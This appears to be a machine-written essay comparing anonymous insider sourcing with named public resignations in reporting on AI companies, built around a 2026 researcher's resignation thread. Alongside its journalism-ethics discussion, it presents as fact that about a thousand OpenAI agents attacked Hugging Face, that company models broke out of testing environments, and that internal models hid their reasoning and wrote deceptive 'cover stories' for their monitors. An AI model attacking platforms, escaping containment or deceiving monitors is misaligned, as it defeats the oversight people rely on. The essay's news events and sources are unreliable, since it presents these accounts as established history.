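# Anonymous insider sources and named public resignations in AI journalism

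## How insiders' accounts of AI companies reach the public

People inside artificial intelligence companies tell outsiders what happens there mainly through anonymous sourcing and public resignation. An anonymous source talks to a reporter, who knows the source's identity but leaves the name out of the story. Someone who resigns in public, signs a letter or testifies before a legislature puts their own name to the account, and has often given up their job to do it. Reporters and legislators have relied on both kinds of account in dealing with the frontier AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and a few others), which train the most capable models.

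Journalists depend on insiders in most industries, but they have unusually few other sources on AI companies. The companies test new models privately before release and decide which results to publish. Their staff sign confidentiality agreements, and some former employees have also signed non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticize the company. Outside inspectors need the company's invitation. After about a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), who used to forecast AI progress for OpenAI, objected to the terms in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He told a US Senate subcommittee that there had been several such incidents, and that METR could investigate only one of them and got six days on the premises.

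In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else." OpenAI had just fired all three from safety jobs, and former insiders have an obvious interest in convincing people that insiders matter. Still, the companies' official representatives have not provided this information themselves. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reported that at a hearing that October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not tell the New York City Council how big the risk of losing control of AI is.

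### Leaks, whistleblowers and defections

In ordinary usage, to leak is to pass non-public information to an outsider without the organization's open consent. The leaker need not be a dissident. Politicians also feed reporters information anonymously to see how the public reacts, which McBride (2025), in *Is NPR using more anonymous sources in the Trump II era?*, calls "authorized leaks." An AI company can do the same, so a reader who sees information attributed to "a person familiar with the company's plans" cannot assume that the company objected to its disclosure.

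A whistleblower is someone who discloses what they believe to be wrongdoing or danger to a person or body that could act on it, such as a board, regulator, legislator or newspaper. The public may or may not learn the whistleblower's name. Statutes that protect whistleblowers define the term more narrowly.

In a named defection, a current or former employee publicly breaks with an AI company under their own name. Many named defectors are also whistleblowers, though the company may describe them differently. OpenAI said it fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni for mishandling sensitive information. The three said the company was punishing them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). In a letter, they also denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news outlet.

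### What a reporter may print

Before or during an interview, the reporter and source agree on how much can be published and how the source will be identified. The Associated Press's statement of news values (2024) defines four terms that cover most of these agreements. On the record, the reporter can use the information and quote the source by name. On background, the reporter can publish the information under negotiated conditions, usually describing the source's position instead of naming them. On deep background, the reporter can use the information but cannot attribute it to anyone. Off the record, the reporter cannot publish the information.

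Suppose that Maria Lopez, an imaginary safety engineer, tells a reporter: "We cut testing of the new model from six weeks to nine days."

| Ground rule | What readers would see |
|---|---|
| On the record | "We cut testing of the new model from six weeks to nine days," said Maria Lopez, a safety engineer at the company. |
| On background | The company cut testing of its new model from six weeks to nine days, according to an employee who worked on the tests. She asked for anonymity because she feared losing her job. |
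| On deep background | It has been learned that the company cut testing of its new model from six weeks to nine days. |
| Off the record | Nothing. The reporter may go looking for a document, or for a second person who will confirm it. |

The stilted opening of the deep-background version comes from an Oxford University Press journalism textbook page. The page advises reporters to avoid such information unless they are highly confident in it and their supervisors approve.

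Journalists and their sources disagree about what these terms mean. According to the same textbook page, some sources say "off the record" when they mean "on background." The US State Department holds that reporters may not use off-the-record information in any way, but many reporters treat it as a lead, and AP lets its staff pursue it with other sources. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*, a guide from New York University, therefore advises reporters to drop the jargon and agree with the source on the exact words that will describe them. This is especially useful to an engineer who has never spoken to the press, because AP reporters assume that an interview is on the record unless the source sets conditions, preferably at the start. An engineer who sets none can be quoted by name.

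Sources can negotiate how a reporter describes them, and a source may want a description that misleads. I. Lewis Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, once asked Judith Miller of the *New York Times* to call him a "former Hill staffer." This was true, since he had worked in Congress years before, but it would have hidden the White House's involvement. Miller agreed, though she later said that she had planned to renegotiate, and she never wrote the story. In AI reporting, the problem is usually that a description reveals too much. A team that tests one kind of risk may have a dozen members, so "an employee who worked on the tests" would narrow the search to twelve people. McBride recounts that NPR, the US public radio network, protected a woman who had lost her job over a social media post by not naming her employer. A reporter writing about OpenAI can seldom do that, because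 the story is about the company.

### What newsrooms require before they withhold a name

At least one editor usually knows who an anonymous source is. At AP, the reporter's news manager must know the source's identity and keep it secret. Reuters' *Standards & Values* treats a source's agreement as one with the agency, and requires a journalist to disclose the name to a supervisor who asks on legitimate editorial grounds. The *New York Times* adopted a "hard-and-fast rule" that at least one editor must know the identity before publication, according to a 2016 staff memo that the journalism institute Poynter (2016) published in full. Allan Siegal, then the paper's standards editor, told WNYC Studios that this requirement was the main novelty in an earlier version of its rules. A reporter at any of these organizations therefore cannot guarantee that no one else will ever learn a source's identity.

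AP reporters treat interviews as on the record unless the source asks for anonymity or other conditions, which they negotiate at the start. At the end, the reporter tries again to get some or all of the background material on the record. AP uses the rest only if it is information vital to the report, the reporter cannot get it any other way, and the source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. The news manager vets the material before the story goes to the editing desk. AP then normally wants a second source and holds the story while reporters look for one. In rare cases, it accepts a single authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that nobody could question its accuracy. The published story must explain why the source wanted anonymity and, where it matters, the source's motive for talking, and it cannot describe the source only as "a source."

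Other newsrooms emphasize different criteria. According to *Who said that?* (Ashford-Grooms, 2025), NPR's editors ask whether the person faces consequences that could harm their life or livelihood, and only certain senior editors can approve a request for anonymity. A current AI employee who fears dismissal would meet that standard fairly easily. A former employee would need to cite another risk, perhaps one arising from a confidentiality agreement. Reuters will run a story based on one unnamed source in exceptional cases, with special authorization, and tells its journalists to weigh a source's track record, position and motive.

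The 2016 *Times* memo set its strictest rule for stories whose main news came entirely from unnamed people. A department head had to discuss each one with one of the paper's three most senior editors, in a separate conversation about the sourcing alone. The executive editor, Dean Baquet, accepted that the paper would sometimes lose a scoop as a result. Most AI stories about internal disputes would have required that conversation, since often only unnamed staff will confirm the main news.

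Readers see little of this beyond the explanation in the story, and editors have long complained about the quality of those explanations. CJR's *NYT Internal Memo Addresses Anonymous Sourcing* (2010) excerpted a memo from that year in which Phil Corbett, the *Times* standards editor, wrote that the paper had described sources as "not authorized" to speak nearly 300 times in a year, and that the phrase usually stated the obvious. Ashford-Grooms gave much the same phrase as a model in 2025. Readers learn almost nothing from it about a source at an AI company, where hardly anyone is authorized to speak. They also cannot tell how strictly an editor applied the written rules to a particular story.

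### The limits on unnamed opinion

AP, Reuters and the *Times* restrict anonymous opinion more than anonymous fact. AP accepts information from anonymous sources but "not opinion or speculation." Reuters wants every quoted opinion to come from a named source. The 2016 *Times* memo ruled out speculation and interpretation from people who insisted on anonymity, with rare exceptions. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative also warns against anonymous accusations and insults, partly because the target cannot tell who is making them or why. Opinion pages have occasionally published anonymous opinion. The *Times* once ran an essay by a "senior official in the Trump administration" whose identity the editors knew, and the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* leaves open whether that decision was wise.

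These limits matter a good deal for AI because much of what worried employees want to say is a forecast. Kokotajlo told the senators he would guess there is about a 50% chance that AI systems will be doing the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. Under AP's rules, a story could not include the same guess from an unnamed employee, but it could include that employee's report that the company had shortened a safety test. As a result, unnamed sources mostly supply facts about events inside a company, while judgments about where the technology is heading come mostly from named people. Comparing the accuracy or persuasiveness of named and unnamed sources therefore partly means comparing forecasts with factual reports.

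### The forms that named defection takes

A resignation post is the quickest way for an insider to reach the public, and no editor reviews it first. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He warned of unsafe development practices and said people were underestimating what AI could do, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an AP story from the next day. An op-ed needs an opinion editor's approval but reaches a newspaper's readers. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, published one in the *New York Times* in October 2025.

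A court filing puts an account into a legal record, where the other side can contest it. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's restructuring. Testimony lets legislators ask questions and get immediate answers. Insiders can easily combine these forms, as Coxon did by testifying before the New York City Council within a month of the post.

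Signed letters are harder to classify, because signing one does not always mean breaking with an employer. Korbak, Wang and Balesni used theirs to protest against their own dismissal, which is plainly a break. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, so an Anthropic employee who signed it was not breaking with the company's chief executive.

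### Named or unnamed, employed or departed

People can also criticize their company by name and stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), answered Coxon's post by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, published a *Personal Statement on AI Risk* with the warning that models "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not." And some people leave without ever giving a name. Whether an insider is named and whether they still work at the company are separate matters, which gives four cells:

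| | Still employed | Departed |
|---|---|---|
| **Named** | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agrees with Coxon | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic in a post on X |
| **Unnamed** | Four OpenAI employees sign the 2024 Right to Warn letter, on protections for AI whistleblowers, without their names | Two former OpenAI employees sign the same letter without theirs |

Newspaper sources fill the bottom row as well, and the common phrase "current and former employees" lumps its two cells together.

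The usual comparison is between an employee who talks to a reporter anonymously (bottom left cell) and one who resigns publicly (top right). These two differ in both anonymity and employment, so if senators pay more attention to the second, either difference might be the reason. A name lets senators check who is talking and call the person to testify, and giving up a well-paid job is some evidence of sincerity. Comparing Hubinger with an unnamed colleague better isolates the effect of the name, and comparing Coxon with Hubinger better isolates the effect of leaving. Even then, the "departed" column includes people who left in different ways. Coxon chose to go, whereas OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and people may suspect a dismissed employee of holding a grudge.

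## The case for resigning and speaking under one's own name

One argument for going public is that outsiders can check and question a named person. A reporter, and usually an editor, can check an anonymous source's job, but former colleagues, rival reporters, the company and anyone else can check a named person's and object if the person has exaggerated. Outsiders can also ask questions, and the answers may narrow or refute the original claim. If the claim proves wrong, the public knows who made it, which gives the speaker a reason to be careful. Legislators can call a named person to testify at a hearing, and that person can also appear on television, whereas an anonymous source reaches the public only through a reporter's story.

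Resigning should make a named warning more credible. When AI companies talk about how dangerous their technology could be, skeptics suspect them of trying to make their products seem all-powerful, as AP pointed out in September 2026. An employee who holds shares and warns of catastrophe invites the same suspicion, though someone who has quit invites less of it. Leaving also frees people to talk. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

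If this argument is right, outsiders should give more weight to a warning from someone who has resigned and given their name than to the same warning from an unnamed employee. But most of the benefits of giving a name depend on someone checking the warning and questioning the person who made it. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test of the argument because it drew so much attention.

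### What Coxon said

Coxon, a 27-year-old from Britain who had studied mathematics, worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general abilities from very large amounts of data. Coxon announced his resignation in a thread on X on the evening of Tuesday, September 8, 2026, though some early coverage, including *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), put it on the Monday. The journalist Andy Revkin reprinted the whole thread that night in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026).

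Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic "is acting responsibly" and that they "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, and a self-improving system develops its own successors without human help.

He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Anthropic's staff, in his account, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He thought a gamble of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack."

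The most widely repeated part of the thread described his colleagues' beliefs. He wrote that those developing AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

Coxon was hopeful that American companies would agree to slow down, and he thought the Hugging Face attack had made such agreements more likely. He thought preventing a global race might take measures that require greater sacrifices, and he mentioned a temporary ban on improving what models can do. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions." He did not explicitly ask them to quit.

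### How far it traveled

AP reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. They had over 115 million views on Wednesday, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026). All three figures are presumably view counts, so the number of people who saw the posts was probably smaller.

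Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive interview and soon spoke to Axios, WIRED and *Time*. The country singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, wrote that an AI warning had come up for the first time in her group chat with reporters who cover other subjects. An arts and culture reporter in the chat asked her what to do about the apocalypse.

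The first news stories mostly repeated Coxon's thread in his own words. AP and Fortune added that both companies' models had recently broken out of testing environments, and that two of his Anthropic colleagues had publicly agreed with him. Neither company immediately answered AP's requests for comment. The technology site Gizmodo was "gobsmacked" by the size of the reaction to what it called "not-at-all breaking news."

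It had a point, since others had said much the same under their own names and reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg compared three resignation posts:

| Who resigned | When | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 100 million within days |

All three resigned and gave their names, so neither fact can explain why Coxon's post spread so much further. Lichtenberg mainly attributes the difference to timing. Americans had turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and by September 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. The July break-ins had also given people a concrete example of AI systems doing harm that nobody had asked for.

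Lichtenberg also offered a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, and then repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was more credible than Leike or Sharma. Speaking under one's own name seems to be more a precondition for this kind of attention than a cause of it.

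### What checking and questioning turned up

Coxon's technical background is more credible because one of his critics acknowledged it. A week after the thread, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, published a long attack on him titled *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). Goertzel nevertheless called Coxon "the real thing technically," citing a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a mathematics education at Trinity College, Cambridge.

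Accounts differ on how long Coxon had been at Anthropic. He told Axios four months, while Goertzel noted that published figures went as low as six weeks. Anyone can notice such a discrepancy when the person is named, but only someone with access to the employment records can settle it.

The most valuable check came from an interview. Coxon had written that neither company was acting responsibly, which a reader could easily have taken to mean that he had watched Anthropic neglect safety. The day after the thread, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." This large qualification changes what his resignation is evidence of. By then the thread already had over 115 million views, and most of its readers probably never saw the qualification.

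When insiders give their names, other people can ask questions that the first reporter missed, and can keep asking for months. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) describes Coxon taking questions in front of about 200 people at Stanford on November 9. Rob Reich, a political scientist who advises California's governor on AI, asked whether an intelligence explosion, a runaway period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, was close. Coxon predicted that AI would get better at strategy, forecasting and persuasion. Mehran Sahami, who chairs Stanford's computer science department, asked whether companies could measure, before releasing a model, how much unemployment it would cause. Coxon said this was hard to do and recommended releasing models in small steps.

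The Stanford event produced more proposals than evidence. Forlini had complained in September that Coxon gave the public nothing to act on. This was a little harsh, since the thread did mention a temporary ban, and Coxon told Time that companies should at least agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement, the use of powerful AI to build its successors. By November, Coxon had a proposal specific enough to write into law. He wanted to cap training new models at 5% of AI computing power, with an international agency monitoring chips to enforce the limit.

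### Whether he can be held to it

People can hold a named speaker responsible only for claims that could turn out to be wrong. At Stanford, Coxon told technically minded students that they had about a year to contribute at the leading companies before self-improving AI took over the work. Because he spoke under his own name, people can hold him to that prediction in November 2027.

Coxon risks much less with his famous sentence about the end of the decade, which says that people building AI believe it *could* kill everyone by then. If everyone is still alive in 2030, the sentence may still have been true, because it describes what his colleagues believed in 2026. Those colleagues could have contradicted it, but the ones who spoke up, including Evan Hubinger, agreed with him. Amrith Ramkumar, who interviewed Coxon for the *Wall Street Journal*, pointed out on PBS NewsHour that others at Anthropic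 could have distanced themselves after the story ran, but one of its top scientists backed it instead.

Stanciuc noted that Anthropic said nothing officially in the first days. Companies have many reasons to keep quiet about a departing employee, so the silence need not be an admission. Anthropic had also filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, which would make most companies careful about what they say. Naming yourself gives your employer the chance to contradict you, but if the employer stays silent, outsiders may learn less than supporters of naming expect.

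The argument about public appearances held up best. Coxon could sit for interviews, answer a professor on stage and testify before the New York City Council, none of which an unnamed researcher could have done. Rozen reported for Reuters that lawmakers also reacted more broadly than they had to earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff. AP could not have run most of the thread from an unnamed researcher under its rules on anonymous opinion.

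### What a name does not show

Critics of the thread mostly complained that it contained no evidence. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots, or an example of leaders noticing that the technology was slipping out of their control and carrying on anyway. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that it would lead to "terrible policy." Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle on either OpenAI or Anthropic," because he had revealed no private information about their practices. Coxon seems to have agreed with some of this, since according to Gizmodo he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

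A name and a job title show that someone was inside the company. They don't show that the person saw the particular thing they are talking about, and Coxon's claims vary a good deal in this respect:

| Coxon's claim | How he could know |
|---|---|
| Senior people express fear in private that they play down in the press | He says he heard them |
| OpenAI staff take the stakes less seriously than Anthropic staff do | He worked at both, though he knew only some of the staff |
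| Neither company is acting responsibly | This is a judgment, and it depends on the standard |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | This is a forecast, informed by his work on training models |

Of Coxon's claims, only the one about private fears is testimony in the ordinary sense, but Coxon's defenders can reply that it was also the one that mattered most. Many people suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger to impress investors, and an insider who had heard the same worries in private could say that they were sincere. Coxon didn't need a leaked document to report what colleagues said at work, although one would have helped. On this reading, Krietzberg is correct that Coxon was not exposing wrongdoing, but this is a weak objection because Coxon had not set out to do so.

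The reply works less well for some of what he said later. At Stanford he claimed that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that worried employees won't leave en masse. This is a claim about executives' motives, which a pretraining researcher would not ordinarily hear them discuss. He also said that people at Constellation, an AI safety research center, and people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast, had privately discussed whether an Anthropic-led coup against the US government would benefit the world. This is much more specific than anything in the thread, and the people concerned can dispute it. But discussing whether a coup would be good is very different from planning one, and readers can't tell from Coxon's name alone whether he was present or heard about the discussion from someone else.

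### What people lose when they leave

Someone who resigns stops receiving new inside information. If Coxon spent four months at Anthropic, he had left OpenAI by about May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He was entitled to call the attack a warning shot, as he did, but he was an outsider to OpenAI's handling of it. By the time he spoke at Stanford, he had also been out of Anthropic for two months, which is a long time at companies that release several models a year.

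Defenders of naming can point out that listeners know roughly when Coxon worked where, and can discount what he says about later events. They usually can't do that with "a person familiar with the company's plans," who may have left a year ago. Some of what a former employee knows also stays true after they leave. A company can cancel a project quickly, but the commercial pressure that Coxon described is unlikely to have changed much between September and November.

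Former employees can stay informed by talking to friends who still work at the company. This is useful, but it weakens the argument for speaking under one's own name, because the public then gets a named person's version of what unnamed people said. Editors may not have learned who those people are or asked how they know.

Worried people may do more good by staying. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, has long encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. Coxon told the Stanford student paper that protesting at the company level is less effective than organizing nationally, and that countries would ultimately need to coordinate. Someone who believes that has less reason to stay. But he didn't sound confident that leaving had worked. Two months after one of the most widely seen posts about AI risk, he said, "I very much feel like I'm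 still shouting into the wind."

### Contracts and vague statements

Some of the vagueness in named statements may come from contracts. The technology newsletter Platformer argued this about the 2024 Right to Warn letter, whose signers raised general concerns without describing specific incidents. An employee who has promised confidentiality can usually say "I think this company is reckless" at less legal risk than "on this date we skipped this test." Speaking under one's own name increases the risk because the company knows whom to sue.

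This may be why Coxon's thread included no emails or screenshots. He may equally have had none, and what he told Axios about Anthropic suggests he didn't, at least none that showed safety violations. Readers of a vague statement usually can't tell whether the speaker is holding something back.

Defenders' best reply is that a general statement can be a beginning. Despite her complaints, Forlini thought Coxon's lack of detail might set an easier precedent for colleagues who don't want the burden of proof. A named person can also give more detail later, when a reporter or legislator asks, as Coxon did with his proposals. Still, the industry's most famous resignation didn't tell anyone in September whether a particular safety test had been skipped.

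### When the speaker becomes the story

Once people knew who Coxon was, they started looking into him. Two days after the thread, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, that the story had become "a lot more complicated."

His finances came up first, and mostly helped him. He told Axios that he had quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of getting rich on the technology he was warning about. It protects him only partly, because he kept his equity in OpenAI. But he attacked OpenAI too, and the slowdown he wants is unlikely to help its share price.

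Coxon's politics caused more trouble. Goertzel argued that Coxon had arrived with his mind made up, and that the press had wrongly presented him as a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. In 2021, before working on the most advanced language models, Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology." Goertzel wrote that the college had reportedly taken money from funds tied to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible and often ranks AI among the greatest dangers. He also repeated a claim that Coxon had received a scholarship from a foundation close to the movement, though he called the exact figure "online gossip." He saw the resignation as a well-timed piece of advocacy, and noted that Coxon had told *Time* he hoped to do public communication work next.

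Part of this is guilt by association. Goertzel brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who supported effective altruism, but he has no bearing on what Coxon heard at Anthropic. Goertzel also has a stake, since he is trying to build the kind of AI that Coxon wants to slow down. But he has a reasonable point about evidence. If someone joins a leading AI company with no prior view of AI risk and leaves frightened, that suggests there is something frightening inside. Their fear is much weaker evidence if they already had it when they joined.

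Coxon's thread described how long he had worked at the companies and what people there believed. It didn't mention his earlier views or claim that they had changed. His report of his colleagues' fears doesn't depend on those views, except that a worried person may notice worried colleagues more readily. Defenders of naming would add that Goertzel could make his argument only because Coxon had signed his name. Readers who distrust effective altruists could take his background into account, which they could not have done with a story attributed to "a researcher at Anthropic."

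## The case for reporting on current employees without naming them

People who defend anonymous sourcing accept that readers can't look into a source's background, because they think the public gets facts it could not get otherwise. They argue that current employees know what is happening now, and that most of them won't talk if the reporter names them. They also say that a reporter can check several employees' accounts against each other, and that a source who keeps the job can talk again later.

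### What current employees know

In June 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff at a question-and-answer session that the company would release its next model, GPT 5.6, only as a preview for a small group of partners. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati learned this within days from two people familiar with the matter. A researcher who had resigned in May would have had to hear it from someone else.

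Access to insiders matters more for facts that a company would never announce than for release plans, which soon become public anyway. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as joint head of an OpenAI team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The same month, Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited unnamed sources who said OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power to work on the most dangerous kind of AI and never delivered it. OpenAI's records would show whether the 20% figure is right, while Leike's statement is a judgment that people can dispute indefinitely.

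### Why they keep their names out

Some employees, including Evan Hubinger, Dan Selsam and the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, have spoken under their own names, but mostly to give opinions and forecasts. Employees seem much less willing to put their names to a specific fact that embarrasses the company.

The signers of the 2024 Right to Warn letter wanted to expose problems, but Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Daniel Kokotajlo in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter. Kokotajlo said "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. A month later, the Washington Post relied on three unnamed people to report how long OpenAI had spent testing a particular model.

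Those three told the Post that they feared retaliation. Reporters can't easily check such a fear, but OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni gives their former colleagues grounds for it, whichever side is right about the reason. Huo reported that the dispute also covered work with outside researchers, so an employee considering giving a reporter a test schedule would have reason to worry. Employees can also go to regulators confidentially, as whistleblowers did in 2024 when they complained about OpenAI to the US securities regulator, but regulators don't have to make what they learn public.

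### One week for GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It later started a "preparedness" program to check whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which it defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or many people killed or severely harmed. GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first big chance to use the program's new testing procedure.

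In July, the Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into one week. Three sources "familiar with the matter" said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry so that OpenAI could meet a launch date set by its leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

The story cites no internal documents, but a representative of the company's preparedness team, whom the Post also left unnamed, confirmed its central fact, that the evaluations took one week and the timing was tight. He maintained that a week was enough. He said he had discussed the schedule in April with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the evaluations found anything alarming. The team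 also held rehearsals and lined up human evaluators in several cities. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

"Rushed safety tests" makes this sound like a bigger scandal than it was. The employees who objected had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they were upset that OpenAI had treated its own procedure as an afterthought. The representative's defense also has a weak point. A week may have been enough time to run the tests but not to think about the results. OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group to study them and recommend changes, and his team warned the group beforehand that its time would be limited.

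The Post's story appeared about two months after the launch. Inside sources could in principle have spoken out while OpenAI still had time to extend the tests, but the public heard nothing until the model was in use.

### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, nine months after the Post's story, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing times from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days for a new model, o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless," and some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as its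 models helping with biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

City AM mentions no documents. It also summarizes OpenAI's answer that the company still prioritized safety, through automated tools and tests on "near final" models. That is a reasonable reply to the figure for testing time, since a company that automates its tests can do more in a week, but a poor one to the people who said the tests themselves had become less thorough. Readers could not settle that point because they could see neither the old tests nor the new ones.

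Together, the two newspapers' reports are a good argument for using sources who keep their jobs. Held had said that OpenAI would allow more time. People still working on the tests could compare that commitment with the schedule for o3, which someone who had resigned over GPT-4o could not have done. Nobody outside the newspapers knows whether any of the eight had also spoken to the Post. This time the news came out before the launch, but only just, as OpenAI released o3 five days later, on April 16.

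### Lax security and unreleased models

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with planting it. Three weeks later, AsiaOne published the Reuters story *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information fairly easily.

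The five also explained that the weakness came from OpenAI keeping most of its code in one large repository, where anyone with access to the code could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred a spy, but AI agents can now search through it.

The reporters had some support from outside this group. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote under his own name that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." A court filing alleges that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. The allegation doesn't involve code, but it fits the complaint that staff could find too much.

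OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said that the company invests heavily in security. OpenAI also said that the repository did not contain the model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and that it held much of its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls. One of the unnamed sources agreed that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive work, which is some reassurance that the reporters weren't just collecting grievances.

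Later that month, the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some people wanted to keep future models for internal use only, and others wanted to stop training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

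Mills had at least eight times as many sources as the Post but fewer facts that anyone could check. The most concrete claim was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Mills attributed this to sources without identifying a model or a test. Much of the rest was opinion and prediction, which the AP's rules would have kept out, including one researcher's forecast that models smarter than people would manage to trick them. Mills did have to ask many employees to find out what they think, but two dozen people who chose to talk to a reporter are not a representative sample of two companies with thousands of staff.

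### How much agreement is worth

Reporters guard against a mistaken or malicious source mainly by finding another one. How much this helps depends on whether the sources could have made the same mistake. Suppose that each of three people has a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong about how long a test took. The chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125 if their errors are independent, but still 1 in 5 if they all heard the figure from the same colleague.

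A reporter can ask each source how they know something, but readers usually learn only how many sources there were. "Three people familiar with the matter" could describe three people with independent knowledge or three people repeating the same office rumor. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the Financial Times' eight sources were a mixture of OpenAI staff and outside testers. If that is right, the sourcing looks fairly strong, since people at different organizations are less likely to be repeating the same rumor.

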